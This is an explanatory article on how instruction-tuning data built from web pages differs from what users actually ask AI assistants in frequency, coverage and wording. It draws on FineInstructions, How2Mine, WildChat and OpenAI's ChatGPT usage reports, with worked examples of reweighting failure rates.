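# The mismatch between training tasks derived from web text and what users ask AI assistants

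## What is the difference between a web-derived task and a real request?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model trained to follow instructions written in ordinary language. Developers need a very large number of example instructions to train one, and the web is a cheap, plentiful source. People post questions there, and a model can write more questions to fit almost any page. A web-derived task is an instruction obtained from web text in either way and used for training or testing. A logged request is a recorded message from a real user to an assistant. The two overlap, but they differ in which tasks appear, how often, and in what words, so an assistant can do well on web-derived tasks and worse on requests from its users.

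### Pre-training and instruction tuning

The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. As it processes a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Most of a model's knowledge and most of the cost of training come from this stage, as *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce another one, since web pages often list several in a row.

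Instruction tuning teaches the model the habit. It works much like pre-training, but the text consists of instructions paired with good responses, and there is far less of it. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose makers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, released all of the training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion, less than 1% as many, for post-training, meaning instruction tuning and the refinements that follow it. The stages are not cleanly separated, because Ettinger and colleagues also put some instruction data into an intermediate stage of 100 billion tokens before instruction tuning.

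Whoever builds a dataset has to choose its instruction distribution, meaning which kinds of requests it contains, how often each kind occurs, and how the requests are worded. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of the about 2.1 million examples used in Olmo 3's instruction tuning. WildChat, a public collection of logged conversations, supplied 302,406 of them, or about one in seven, and four mathematics datasets supplied about 270,000. A developer may want that much mathematics whether or not users ask for it, so a training mix that differs from the users' mix is not necessarily a mistake. It becomes a problem when nobody knows how large the difference is or what effect it has.

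### Three ways in which web text implies tasks

Some web pages already have the form of a training pair, with a question that a person posted and an answer to it. An ordinary example is Auto Restorer's *Starting a car after a 20-year hibernation* (2016), in which a reader asks whether to try starting their 1976 Cadillac, whose engine has not run for over 20 years, and what to do first. Several hundred words of advice follow.

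Most web pages contain answers to many questions but don't include the questions themselves. Hagerty's *Why you shouldn’t cold-start a long-dead car* lists what a car needs after years of standing, including an engine that is free to rotate, clean oil, and lubricated cylinder walls. A language model can write a question for the article, perhaps "What should I check before starting a car that has been parked for decades?"

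Patel and colleagues started with queries instead of documents. They gathered about 21.5 million, mostly ones that people had typed into forums, search engines and chatbots. After filtering these, they had a model replace the specifics with blanks, which gave about 18 million templates, and then filled the blanks from web documents. They filled one template, about the effects of a medical or psychological condition, from a post to a mailing list for people with insulin pumps. In the post, a woman called Jill tells two other members that she knows the dental risks of diabetes perfectly well, has a busy life, and still won't floss five times a day. The finished task leaves out her exasperation. Its question is "what effects does diabetes have?", and its answer, about gum disease and a dry mouth, comes from the lines she was objecting to.

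A template preserves some of the phrasing of a user's request, but not how often users make that request. The forum network StackExchange supplied about half of the source queries but no more than 1% of the finished instructions, because the documents and the matching procedure determine which templates get filled.

### The same subject in two versions

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put a free chatbot online and recorded its conversations with the users' consent. Their paper, *WILDCHAT*, quotes a message on the same subject as the Cadillac letter: "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975".

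The Cadillac's owner gives the make, model, year, condition and time out of use, and then asks two questions, while the WildChat user gives a place and a date and asks nothing. That person may want to know what to pay, whether the paperwork will be a problem, or how to get the engine going, and the message could even be the premise of a story. Zhao and colleagues classify it as ambiguous and note that natural prompts are often not explicit, so one exchange is not enough. Auto Restorer's advice to put a teaspoon of motor oil down each spark plug hole is a good answer to the Cadillac letter, but giving it in reply to the junkyard message would mean guessing what the user wants.

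One pair of examples proves little, since forums are full of muddled questions and plenty of people write to assistants in careful paragraphs. But there is reason to expect a difference. The Cadillac's owner was writing to strangers who would probably reply only once, and the publication chose to print the letter. A chat user can type a fragment and correct it after seeing the reply.

### Frequency, coverage and wording

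Web-derived tasks differ from logged requests in frequency, coverage, and wording. Frequency is how often each kind of request occurs, and coverage is whether it occurs at all. Wording is how people phrase a given kind of request, including what they leave out.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, give a small example of all three. They tested a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology that looks up faculty web pages and documents before it answers. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from that material. For comparison, 89 students supplied 322 questions that they had recently needed answered.

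| Part of the mismatch | Measure | Generated from the web pages | Supplied by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Frequency | Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Coverage | Questions about the academic calendar | none | 7.5% |
| Wording | Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |

A typical generated question asks what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while students wrote things like "Timetable?" Generating more questions would probably not have filled the gap in coverage. Kucia and Gawlik found that a random sample of 165 generated questions covered 93% of the categories covered by the full set of 1,851. The additional questions drew on more documents but added few new needs. However, the students were answering a survey, not using a chatbot, and Kucia and Gawlik suspect that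 survey fatigue made their questions shorter than live ones would be.

Logs from a working system show a similar gap in wording. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries sent to a Danish document-lookup system with synthetic sets of the same size. Only 21.0% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, and 40.4% were strings of keywords. One synthetic set imitated keyword queries and averaged 6.5 words per query, close to the real average of 7.0. But 8.8% of the real queries were single words, compared with 0.2% of the imitations, so similar averages can hide different distributions of length. Real requests are not always short, either. People type tersely into something that resembles a search box, but the average user turn in WildChat is nearly 300 tokens long, and lengths vary enormously.

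### How the mix changes a failure rate

A single score for an assistant depends on the mix of requests behind it. Suppose a tester sorts requests into categories. Let p(c) be the share of all requests that fall into category c, and f(c) the share of those on which the assistant fails. The overall failure rate F is the sum, over all the categories, of one times the other:

F = Σ p(c) × f(c)

Two testers who agree on every f(c) can still report different values of F, and even disagree about which assistant is better, if they assume different shares. The following example uses invented numbers for two assistants that receive factual questions and support requests, in which someone wants comfort or help with their feelings.

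| Assistant (invented figures) | Fails on factual questions | Fails on support requests | Overall, 95% factual and 5% support | Overall, 80% factual and 20% support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 30% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| B | 4% | 10% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

At the 95/5 mix, A's rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, and A looks better. At 80/20, it is 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 30% = 7.6%, and B is clearly ahead. The two assistants tie when support requests make up one in eleven, about 9%. A developer who chooses between them with a test built from web pages is in effect assuming that the share of support requests among real users is on the same side of 9% as the share in the test.

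### What reweighting repairs

If the test differs from real use only in how often each kind of request appears, the tester can correct the failure rate by reweighting the failures. Suppose the test has 950 factual questions and 50 support requests, while real requests are 80% factual and 20% support. A fails on 19 of the factual questions and 15 of the support requests. The tester multiplies the factual failures by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and the support failures by 0.20/0.05, or 4. The 19 factual failures then count as 16 and the 15 support failures as 60, for a total of 76 in 1,000, or the correct rate of 7.6%.

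Epidemiologists do the same when they compare death rates in an old and a young population. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) applies this method to tests of language models. Rewriting test prompts in new styles can succeed more often for easy questions than for hard ones, which leaves the rewritten test with too large a share of easy questions. To correct this, the method weights each level of difficulty by its share in the original test. Reweighting makes the result less precise. In the invented example, 50 requests now account for a fifth of the weight, and a failure rate of 30% measured on 50 requests is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

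If the tester removes the 50 support requests from the test, the weight for support becomes 0.20 divided by zero, and there are no support failures to multiply by it. The tester knows that A fails on 2% of the factual questions, which amounts to 1.6% of all traffic. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%, depending on how often A fails on the untested fifth of requests. Dropping the missing category and reporting 2% does not solve this problem.

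*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. Importance weighting gives each training example a weight equal to its probability in the target data divided by its probability in the training data. If the training data cover every case that can occur in the target, the expected weighted error equals the true expected error. If they do not, the expected weighted error is too low for any classifier, assuming an error measure that is always above zero. In the example, the weighted error is 1.6% and the true error is 7.6%. Fang and colleagues add examples from the uncovered region directly to the training data. In their toy demonstration, the training data covered two squares of a four-square grid. Weighting failed completely, while their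 method performed well with one extra example from each square.

Logged data can have this defect too. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT's own traffic. The prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agentic use, where the assistant uses tools to carry out a task itself, than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll note that agentic contexts are largely absent from WildChat and suspect that this explains the larger errors.

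Reweighting also assumes that the assistant fails equally often on web-derived and logged requests within a category. Mark the shares and failure rates as "web" or "log" according to where the requests come from. The gap between the two overall rates then splits into two sums:

F_log − F_web = Σ (p_log − p_web) × f_web + Σ p_log × (f_log − f_web)

Reweighting removes the first sum but doesn't change the second. Suppose, again with an invented number, that A fails on 30% of tidy support requests written from web pages but on 45% of those that users send. The reweighted estimate at 80/20 is still 7.6%, while the real rate is 10.6%.

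The Warsaw chatbot's search placed the right source among the top five results for 82% to 90% of generated questions, depending on the search method, but for only 53% to 55% of students' questions. The drop remained after Kucia and Gawlik controlled for category, and it appeared in six of the seven largest categories that the two sets shared. The exception, class schedules, shows that untidy wording does not always make search harder. Students' bare keywords easily matched the main schedule page, while the generated questions were needlessly complicated.

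The two sets of questions also ranked the search methods differently. A hybrid of keyword and meaning-based search scored highest on the generated questions, but on the students' questions it scored slightly below meaning-based search alone, at 52.7% against 54.5%. Kucia and Gawlik call this an inverted ranking. The gap is only three questions out of 165, so a tie seems the safer reading, but the hybrid took eight times as long as the fastest method and brought no improvement.

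A tester can try dividing the categories more finely, for instance by separating fully described requests from fragments. This turns a difference in wording into a difference in frequency, which weighting can correct if the web-derived set contains enough fragments. In *The Coverage Illusion*, about two in every thousand keyword imitations were single-word queries, compared with 88 in every thousand real queries, so each single-word imitation would need a weight of about 44.

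## How are training tasks made from web text, and what gets filtered out?

Reweighting can only change the proportions of tasks already in a dataset, and which tasks are there depends on how its makers turned web pages into tasks. They decide which pages to use, where the instruction comes from, how closely the answer must follow the page, and which results to discard. Each decision removes some kinds of request, usually for the sake of answer quality.

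### Extracting questions that are already on the page

In the simplest method, a model copies out questions that someone has already answered online. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MAmmoTH2*, collected 10 million question-answer pairs this way to improve models' reasoning. They began with 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and trained a small classifier to distinguish these from random pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used the classifier to find similar pages there, had GPT-3.5 pick the most promising websites, and retrained the classifier on pages from those sites. A second search, followed by a selection by GPT-4, left 18 million documents.

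A language model then searched each document for question-answer pairs. It found about 5 million, but only 30% of the documents contained any, even though the earlier search had targeted pages with such pairs. Many of the answers lacked reasoning, so two models rewrote them to add it and tidy the format. Human annotators checked 50 of the rewritten pairs and found that 78% were better than the originals, but 10% contained made-up material that the rewriting had introduced.

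The rewriting changes the questions too. A worksheet-style question from one web page, "What are the two main ways that minerals are classified?", became "What are the primary criteria used for classifying minerals in mineralogy?" The new version is more formal and no longer specifies two ways. Another question was missing a space between two words, and the rewriting added it. Changes like these make cleaner training data, but they also remove the rough wording that a user might have typed.

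About 87% of the finished pairs came from exam-style sources and 13% from forums, and 82% were about science or mathematics. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the set may underrepresent everyday chat topics. This is to be expected, since the search started with exam problems. Starting there made sense for their purpose, because models trained on the educational pairs beat models trained on the forum pairs on four of five reasoning benchmarks.

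### Writing an instruction to fit a document

Other researchers treated the page as an answer and had a model write the instruction. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the idea from machine translation. An ordinary assistant learns p(y | x), the probability of a response y given an instruction x. The researchers used 3,200 human-written examples to train a "backward" model that learns p(x | y), the probability of an instruction given its response. This model then wrote an instruction for each of about 502,000 passages from web pages.

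Li and colleagues say the method assumes that some web text would make an excellent answer to some user's instruction, and that a model can work out that instruction. Both assumptions can hold for a passage even if nobody would ever send the instruction. One passage in their examples advertises a company that coaches people with disabilities in sport. The backward model wrote a request from the company's owner, asking what to put in leaflets for parents. The request is believable and includes some personal context, but the model invented the person and took all of the context from the advertisement.

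Training on all of the pairs brought no improvement, so Li and colleagues had an assistant model grade each pair from 1 to 5 and kept about 42,000, or one in twelve. Under their grading instructions, a response gets the lowest score if it describes another person's experience or "looks like an answer from a forum". A helpful and complete response still gets only 3 if it contains personal experience or opinion. They wanted examples of how an AI assistant should respond, and an assistant shouldn't claim personal experiences it hasn't had. But the same rule discards a forum reply in which a divorced person comforts someone going through a divorce, along with the request the backward model wrote for it.

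In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) used the same approach, which they called "reverse instructions", on documents from Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of web text. It was cheaper than paying people to write examples, and because the answers were human-written documents, it avoided much of the noise in examples written entirely by a model.

Both methods need pages that read like good answers. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* that many pages don't, because they contain irrelevant material or are badly written. In a third of their 100,000 examples, a model writes an instruction to fit the page, answers it without looking at the page, and then uses the page to revise the answer. The revised answer gains facts from the page without copying its style.

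The other two thirds use the page as part of the instruction. A model invents a request to rewrite the text, the dataset's makers attach the text, and a model carries out the request. In one example, the page describes a research group in the British cannabis industry, and the request is for a 200-word version with headings and a professional tone. Half of the requests concern only part of the page. People use assistants in a similar way when they paste in a text and ask for changes.

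### Asking questions about a document

Other methods, developed for pre-training, add questions to a document or replace the document with questions. Patel and colleagues compare their work with two of these methods, both from 2024. In Instruction Pre-Training, Cheng and colleagues trained a model on academic question-answering datasets and used it to write questions and answers about web pages. In Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues selected high-quality pages from Common Crawl and had a model rephrase them, list their facts, and write questions about them.

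Patel and colleagues point out that the resulting questions often make sense only alongside the source document. Their example is "What club does Helen like?" Someone who has just read a story about Helen can answer this, but nobody would send that question to an assistant without the story. The questions work as reading-comprehension exercises, so their makers usually append them to the page.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of rephrasing web pages in a controlled experiment. The study varies the prompt, the model that does the rephrasing, and the source pages, and tests each combination by training a new model on 21 billion tokens. Some of its prompts turn pages into structured teaching material. An experiment like this finds the conversion that gives the best test scores for the least computing power, so the resulting mix of requests depends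 on what the tests contain.

### FineInstructions step by step

FineInstructions starts from queries that people typed, which Patel and colleagues collected from 20 sources. They used an automatic moderation tool to remove harmful queries. They also removed queries that overlapped with common benchmarks, so that a model could not score well by having seen the test.

A large model, Llama-3.3 70B, first converted roughly 50,000 queries into templates. For each template, it also wrote a short description of the kind of document that could fill the blanks and answer the question. A much smaller model, trained on these examples, converted the remaining queries.

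In one query, a user asked for guidelines for writing a document. The template has blanks for the type of document, the field, the reader's role, the work under review, and the kind of problem. A page of advice on professional writing would be a suitable source.

To find such pages, Patel and colleagues use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They compare the embedding a of a document with the embedding b of a template's description by computing the cosine similarity:

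cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A template is a candidate for a document if their similarity exceeds a hand-picked threshold of 0.865.

A long page may answer several unrelated questions, and a single embedding would blur them together. Each document therefore gets six, one for the whole text and five for regions spaced evenly through it. In a document of T tokens, region k has its centre at token kT/6, and the token at position t counts in proportion to

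exp(−½ ((t − kT/6) / 0.05T)²)

A token 10% of the document's length away from the centre counts about 14% as much as one at the centre. This lets templates match a passage in the middle of a page that is mostly about something else.

When many templates match, the pipeline makes a weighted random choice among them. The weights make the number of blanks resemble that in templates from chatbot conversations, where some requests are simple and others have ten or more blanks. This keeps simple questions from dominating, but it doesn't control the subjects or purposes of the requests.

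Another small model fills in the template's blanks and assembles an answer. The writing template was matched with a medical journal article on how doctors should write up their notes. The finished request asks for guidelines for a medical note, intended for "a physician to review the work of the clinical investigation" of an issue in patient care. The person behind the original query probably had a particular report and reader in mind. The article had neither, so the model filled those blanks with vague phrases, and the request doesn't sound like it came from a particular person. The answer is one new introductory sentence followed by text from the article.

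At least 80% of every answer must be copied from the document. Patel and colleagues prefer human-written text to generated text because a model that writes freely can invent facts and training on generated text can degrade later models. Copying also takes little compute, because the model writes only the first and last words of a passage and a program inserts everything in between.

Finally, a 3.8-billion-parameter judge model grades each pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline keeps pairs that score at least 4. The top grade is for answers that address the query without vague, repetitive or extraneous content. In practice, this step also removes badly filled templates and answers with no basis in the document.

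### How matching changes the mix

The pipeline produced about 1.08 billion instructions from a large pre-training collection. Patel and colleagues report the sources of both the original queries and the templates behind the finished instructions. Besides WildChat and the forums, the main sources were LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations, and GooAQ, a collection of questions from a search engine. The table gives the shares of collected queries as percentages of the listed total, about 22.5 million.

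| Source | Queries collected | Share of collected queries | Share of finished instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 10.6 million | 47% | at most 1% |
| Reddit | 7.47 million | 33% | about 27% |
| GooAQ | 3.01 million | 13% | about 50% |
| WildChat | 657,000 | 2.9% | about 6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 559,000 | 2.5% | about 9% |

Half of the finished instructions are therefore versions of search-engine questions. The share from the two chatbot collections also rose, from about 5% of the queries to about 15% of the instructions, so the pipeline did not simply displace what people ask assistants.

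The collected figures count queries before filtering, so filtering could explain some of StackExchange's decline, but not most of it. Filtering reduced 22.5 million queries to about 18 million templates, a loss of about 4.5 million. Even if all of those had come from StackExchange, the network would still have supplied a third of the templates. Most of its decline must have happened during matching, sampling, filling in or judging.

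Patel and colleagues don't break the decline down by stage, but they report that complex templates are hard to match and fill in. A search question such as "what effects does X have?" has one blank and suits almost any article about an illness, a drug or a law. A typical question on a technical forum describes a particular setup, what the person has tried and what went wrong, so a page fits the template only if it contains all of those details and the solution. If this difficulty explains the decline, the pipeline favours requests that contain little information about the person asking. It would also help explain why only 0.25% of the finished instructions concern code.

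The pipeline spreads its instructions across many templates. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the instructions, and most produced fewer than 1,000. But only 4.3 million of the 18 million templates appear. Some of the missing ones may have matched a page but not been picked in the random draw, so their absence doesn't prove that the web has no answer to them. Patel and colleagues find that the number of different templates in use grows roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents would yield only about 1.7 times as many templates.

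### How2Mine and its filters

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes How2Mine, a pipeline built only for requests about how to do something. The pipeline turned 980,000 web pages into about 351,000 procedures, each with a goal, a list of the things needed, and an ordered list of steps. The pages were all tutorials or how-to guides, drawn evenly from 14 topics that include food, transport, religion and law.

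GPT-4.1 reads each page and extracts a procedure if there is one. A program then discards procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, which would be trivial or too complicated, and those with very repetitive steps. After that, GPT-4.1 removes six kinds of task, for which Chang and colleagues give these examples and reasons:

| What the filter removes | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks about a specific product, person or organisation | Making a pivot table in Microsoft Excel | Whether the steps are right depends on the date and on access to the product |
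| Tasks that involve a user interface | Running an installation command in a terminal | The right step depends on what is on the screen, and interfaces change |
| Open-ended creative work | Writing a poem about autumn | Many results are valid, and choosing among them is a matter of taste |
| Pure mathematics | Finding the square root of 144 | A direct check of the result works better |
| Lists with no fixed order | Sorting papers, selling old gadgets and tidying cupboards | There is no sequence to grade |
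| Unreasonable procedures | How to fail an exam | A bad reference would mislead whoever grades against it |

Most of these reasons concern grading. Chang and colleagues wanted to test whether a model's instructions would work, but they couldn't carry the instructions out. They could only compare them with the steps on the web page, so they kept tasks for which that comparison is informative. The filter doesn't measure how often people want help with a spreadsheet or a poem, and a developer who used the remaining tasks to estimate demand would badly underestimate both.

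In a sample of 140,000 tutorial pages, 87% yielded a procedure, 70% also passed the checks for length and repetition, and 24% also passed the model filter. The model filter removed more pages than the earlier stages did, discarding about two thirds of the tutorial procedures that reached it, compared with fewer than half of those from forums and personal blogs. The filter may discard more of the tutorial procedures because many tutorials are about software. The full run kept 36% of its pages, so the sample is only a rough guide to what each stage removes.

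GPT-4.1 then rewrites the surviving procedures to make them more definite. It removes phrases such as "if desired", and where a page offers a choice between two methods or says what to do in a certain case, it chooses one branch. It also makes the goal more specific until the listed steps are the only natural way to reach it. This gives the grader a clear standard but removes the points where an assistant might have needed to ask the user a question.

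One finished task is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. The steps involve a notary, letters to the other owners, and a 30-day wait for them to decide whether to buy. The goal mentions "the required legal procedure" but no country, although such rules differ by location. Whoever wrote the original page presumably had one country's law in mind. If a user asked an assistant for the same thing, the assistant would need to find out where the user lives.

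### What a document has to contain

Patel and colleagues match a document to a template only if the document can realistically fill in the blanks and answer the resulting question. The details of the request and its answer must therefore come from the same page. This rule keeps answers accurate and still allows a lot of ordinary advice, including advice on health, money and relationships, but it excludes requests whose answers depend on something that only the user has.

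The clearest case is tasks that involve the user's own text, such as translating a letter. A web page may contain a letter but rarely its translation, and a translation written by the model would fail the 80% rule. A heavy rewrite would also fail, since no more than 40 words of a 200-word answer may be new. A proofreading example could satisfy the rule by copying a page almost unchanged, but it would teach the model very little because most published pages have already been corrected.

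Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by having a model write the answer and using the page only as the text to work on. Their dataset includes requests to summarise, shorten and reorganise a text. But the texts are ones their authors were willing to publish, and the requests come from a model told to imagine a user. This material differs from a half-finished application letter that a user sends with a worried note about the gap in 2019.

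Tasks that involve files and tools are even harder to make from web text. If a user asks an assistant to find out why a program crashes, the answer depends on the program, and each step depends on the result of the one before. A web page can describe how somebody else fixed a similar crash, but it doesn't provide files to open or results to react to. How2Mine excludes tasks that involve user interfaces for much the same reason, because a written procedure cannot record what will be on the user's screen.

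Training tasks made from web text don't leave context unstated, because the methods fill in whatever is missing. Every blank in a template gets filled, and a backward model writes an instruction that the page answers, so the instruction tends to point to that answer. The message about the junkyard car could be used as a query, but it would be paired with a page that settled what the person meant. A reply asking what they want to know would usually fail at both of the last two stages of FineInstructions, because few pages contain a suitable question to copy and the judge grades a response on whether it addresses the query.

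Feelings are a less clear-cut case, because they are common on the web. Forum threads contain both a distressed message and a kind reply, which is all the rule requires, and Reddit supplies more than a quarter of the templates behind FineInstructions. The pipelines lose feelings when they process the page. The template that turned Jill's complaint into a question about diabetes kept the medical facts and dropped her annoyance, and replies that draw on personal experience get lower scores under Li and colleagues' grading instructions. Changing a template or a grading rule could recover some of this material, but it could not recover a user's files, which were never on the page.

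## What do people ask assistants, and how far can public logs be trusted?

To judge how much the pipelines leave out, a developer needs to know what people ask assistants. The fullest records are the conversations on companies' live products, which outsiders normally can't read. Outsiders rely instead on public datasets of real users' conversations and on summaries that companies publish. The public datasets are good evidence of what kinds of request exist and how people word them, but they don't reliably show how common each kind is. Nearly a third of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, would have to change category to match the mix on ChatGPT.

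### Who contributed to the public datasets

ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, compared 1,000 of them with WildChat conversations and found much higher rates of explanation, information retrieval and code generation in the ShareGPT sample. They suspect that the difference arose because users chose which conversations to share. People are presumably more likely to share exchanges that went well than clumsy or embarrassing ones.

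Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a collection of a million conversations from a free website they ran from April to August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two they chose, or compare two anonymous models picked at random. They didn't have to register, and the site published model rankings to keep them interested. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses and contain 154 detected languages, led by English, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish. They average two turns (a turn is a user's message and the reply), and the average prompt is 69.5 tokens long, compared with nearly 300 in WildChat. About half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model trained on ShareGPT, and 7,304 were with GPT-4.

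WildChat's conversations come from two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4, and users didn't need an account. The first release covers April 2023 to April 2024 and has a million conversations, with about 2.5 turns each. According to the Allen Institute for AI, most users were developers or were connected to the IT sector.

A larger release extends the collection to July 31, 2025. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* lists 4,743,336 conversations, which remained from 4,804,190 after the removal of sexual content involving minors. They include 122,921 conversations with o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's early reasoning models. Researchers have to apply for this version and give a more specific reason than "for research purposes". The public version, described in *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M*, leaves out everything that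 automatic filters marked as toxic and has 3,199,860 conversations. Most people who use the dataset are therefore working with about two thirds of the 4.8 million conversations in its name.

### What people ask ChatGPT

The most detailed account of production data is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message at random from each. A program removed personal details, and a language model then assigned each message to a category. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because many messages make no sense alone. In one made-up example, a user asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes "10 more".

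No researcher read the ChatGPT messages. To check the classifiers, Chatterji and colleagues compared their labels with human judgements of WildChat conversations, which are public. This is a sensible way to protect privacy, but it assumes that ChatGPT and WildChat conversations are alike in the ways that affect the classifiers' accuracy.

Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together account for nearly 80% of use. From July 2024 to July 2025, practical guidance stayed at about 29%, writing fell from 36% to 24%, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Guidance differs from information in that the answer depends on the person. For example, a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon qualifying times is seeking information, while one who asks for a training plan based on their own goals and fitness is seeking guidance.

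The largest of the finer categories are specific information (18.3%), editing or critiquing text that the user provides (10.6%), tutoring or teaching (10.2%) and how-to advice (8.5%). Computer programming is only 4.2%. About two thirds of the writing requests are to edit, translate or summarize text that the user provides. These requests make up close to a fifth of all messages, and methods like FineInstructions can hardly create such tasks from a web page.

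Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted back. Users who are asking want information or advice, those who are doing want the assistant to produce something, such as an email or code, and those who are expressing share a view or feeling without wanting either. Over the whole period, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. The balance shifted as ChatGPT grew, and by late June 2025 the shares were 51.6%, 34.6% and 13.8%. Doing is much broader than agentic requests because it includes tasks that need no tools, such as rewriting a paragraph.

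This sample excludes users who gave their age as under 18, weren't logged in, had opted out of sharing their messages for training, or had been banned by OpenAI. It also excludes deleted conversations and company and university plans. Deleted conversations are probably more private than average, and people who opt out may have more to protect, so the sample could understate sensitive requests by an amount that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

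### The figures since 2025

OpenAI now updates its figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026) uses this data in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* to report that practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that information-seeking makes up about one message in five, roughly the same share as writing. Multimedia is growing fastest. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts it at 7.8% of messages, after a rise that followed the April 2026 release of a new image generator.

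The new figures don't follow smoothly from the old ones. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, but Chatterji and colleagues had already put them at 27% in June 2025. Either people went back to using ChatGPT for work, or OpenAI changed how it samples or classifies messages. A change in method seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, since Southern also found a smaller rise in information-seeking than in the earlier data. A difference of a few points between two OpenAI reports therefore shouldn't be treated as a change in what people want.

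The regular updates also cover only individual accounts, leaving out enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical requests. Coding's share may have fallen partly because programmers moved to other products, as Chatterji and colleagues suggested for the earlier decline.

### One classifier on three sources

The best direct comparison of public logs with ChatGPT is in an appendix to How2Everything. Chang and colleagues applied OpenAI's categories to LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M and set the results beside OpenAI's published shares. Their table has 23 categories. Adding these up into OpenAI's broader topics gives the following:

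| Topic | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 28.1% | 29.9% | 35.1% |
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | 14.9% | 9.9% |
| Technical help | 7.6% | 18.1% | 15.5% |
| Multimedia | 5.9% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Self-expression | 4.3% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Other or unknown | 4.5% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between two sources can be expressed as one number. If p(c) and q(c) are the shares of category c in the two sources, the number is

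D = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

which is the fraction of conversations in one source that would have to change category to match the other. Over the 23 original categories, D is about 32% between ChatGPT and WildChat and also about 32% between ChatGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Between the two public datasets it is about 26%. They are nearly as far from each other as from ChatGPT, so agreement between them on some point is worth more than either alone, but pooling them wouldn't produce a typical set of requests.

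LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat both underrepresent everyday topics. How-to advice, health and self-care, shopping, cooking and relationships together make up 19.1% of ChatGPT's conversations, but only 9.8% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's and 6.5% of WildChat's. Both public datasets also have too much programming and fiction.

WildChat differs from ChatGPT use mostly in how often each topic appears, which reweighting can address. Health and self-care makes up 5.7% of ChatGPT use but 1.1% of WildChat, so each WildChat conversation on the subject would need a weight of about five. WildChat's 3.2 million conversations still include about 35,000 on the subject, which is plenty for most purposes. But giving more weight to a developer's question about back pain from sitting doesn't show what a new parent or a retired nurse would ask.

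Some of the measured gap may come from differences in method and timing. OpenAI classified one random message per conversation, with the earlier messages as context, whereas Chang and colleagues report shares of conversations. The two approaches could classify a conversation that opens with "hello" and moves on to a tax question differently. LMSYS-Chat-1M also ended nine months before OpenAI's sample began. Chang and colleagues call the differences "systematic skews" and attribute them to the public data coming from unrestricted free services. They treat ChatGPT's shares as the better guide to real use.

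### Claude.ai's traffic is different again

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic used to group its own users' conversations without fixed categories. A model summarises each conversation, a program groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. The system put 94% of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics in the right category. In a million conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans, the largest group was web and mobile app development, with over 10%. Writing, research and education each accounted for 6% to 10%.

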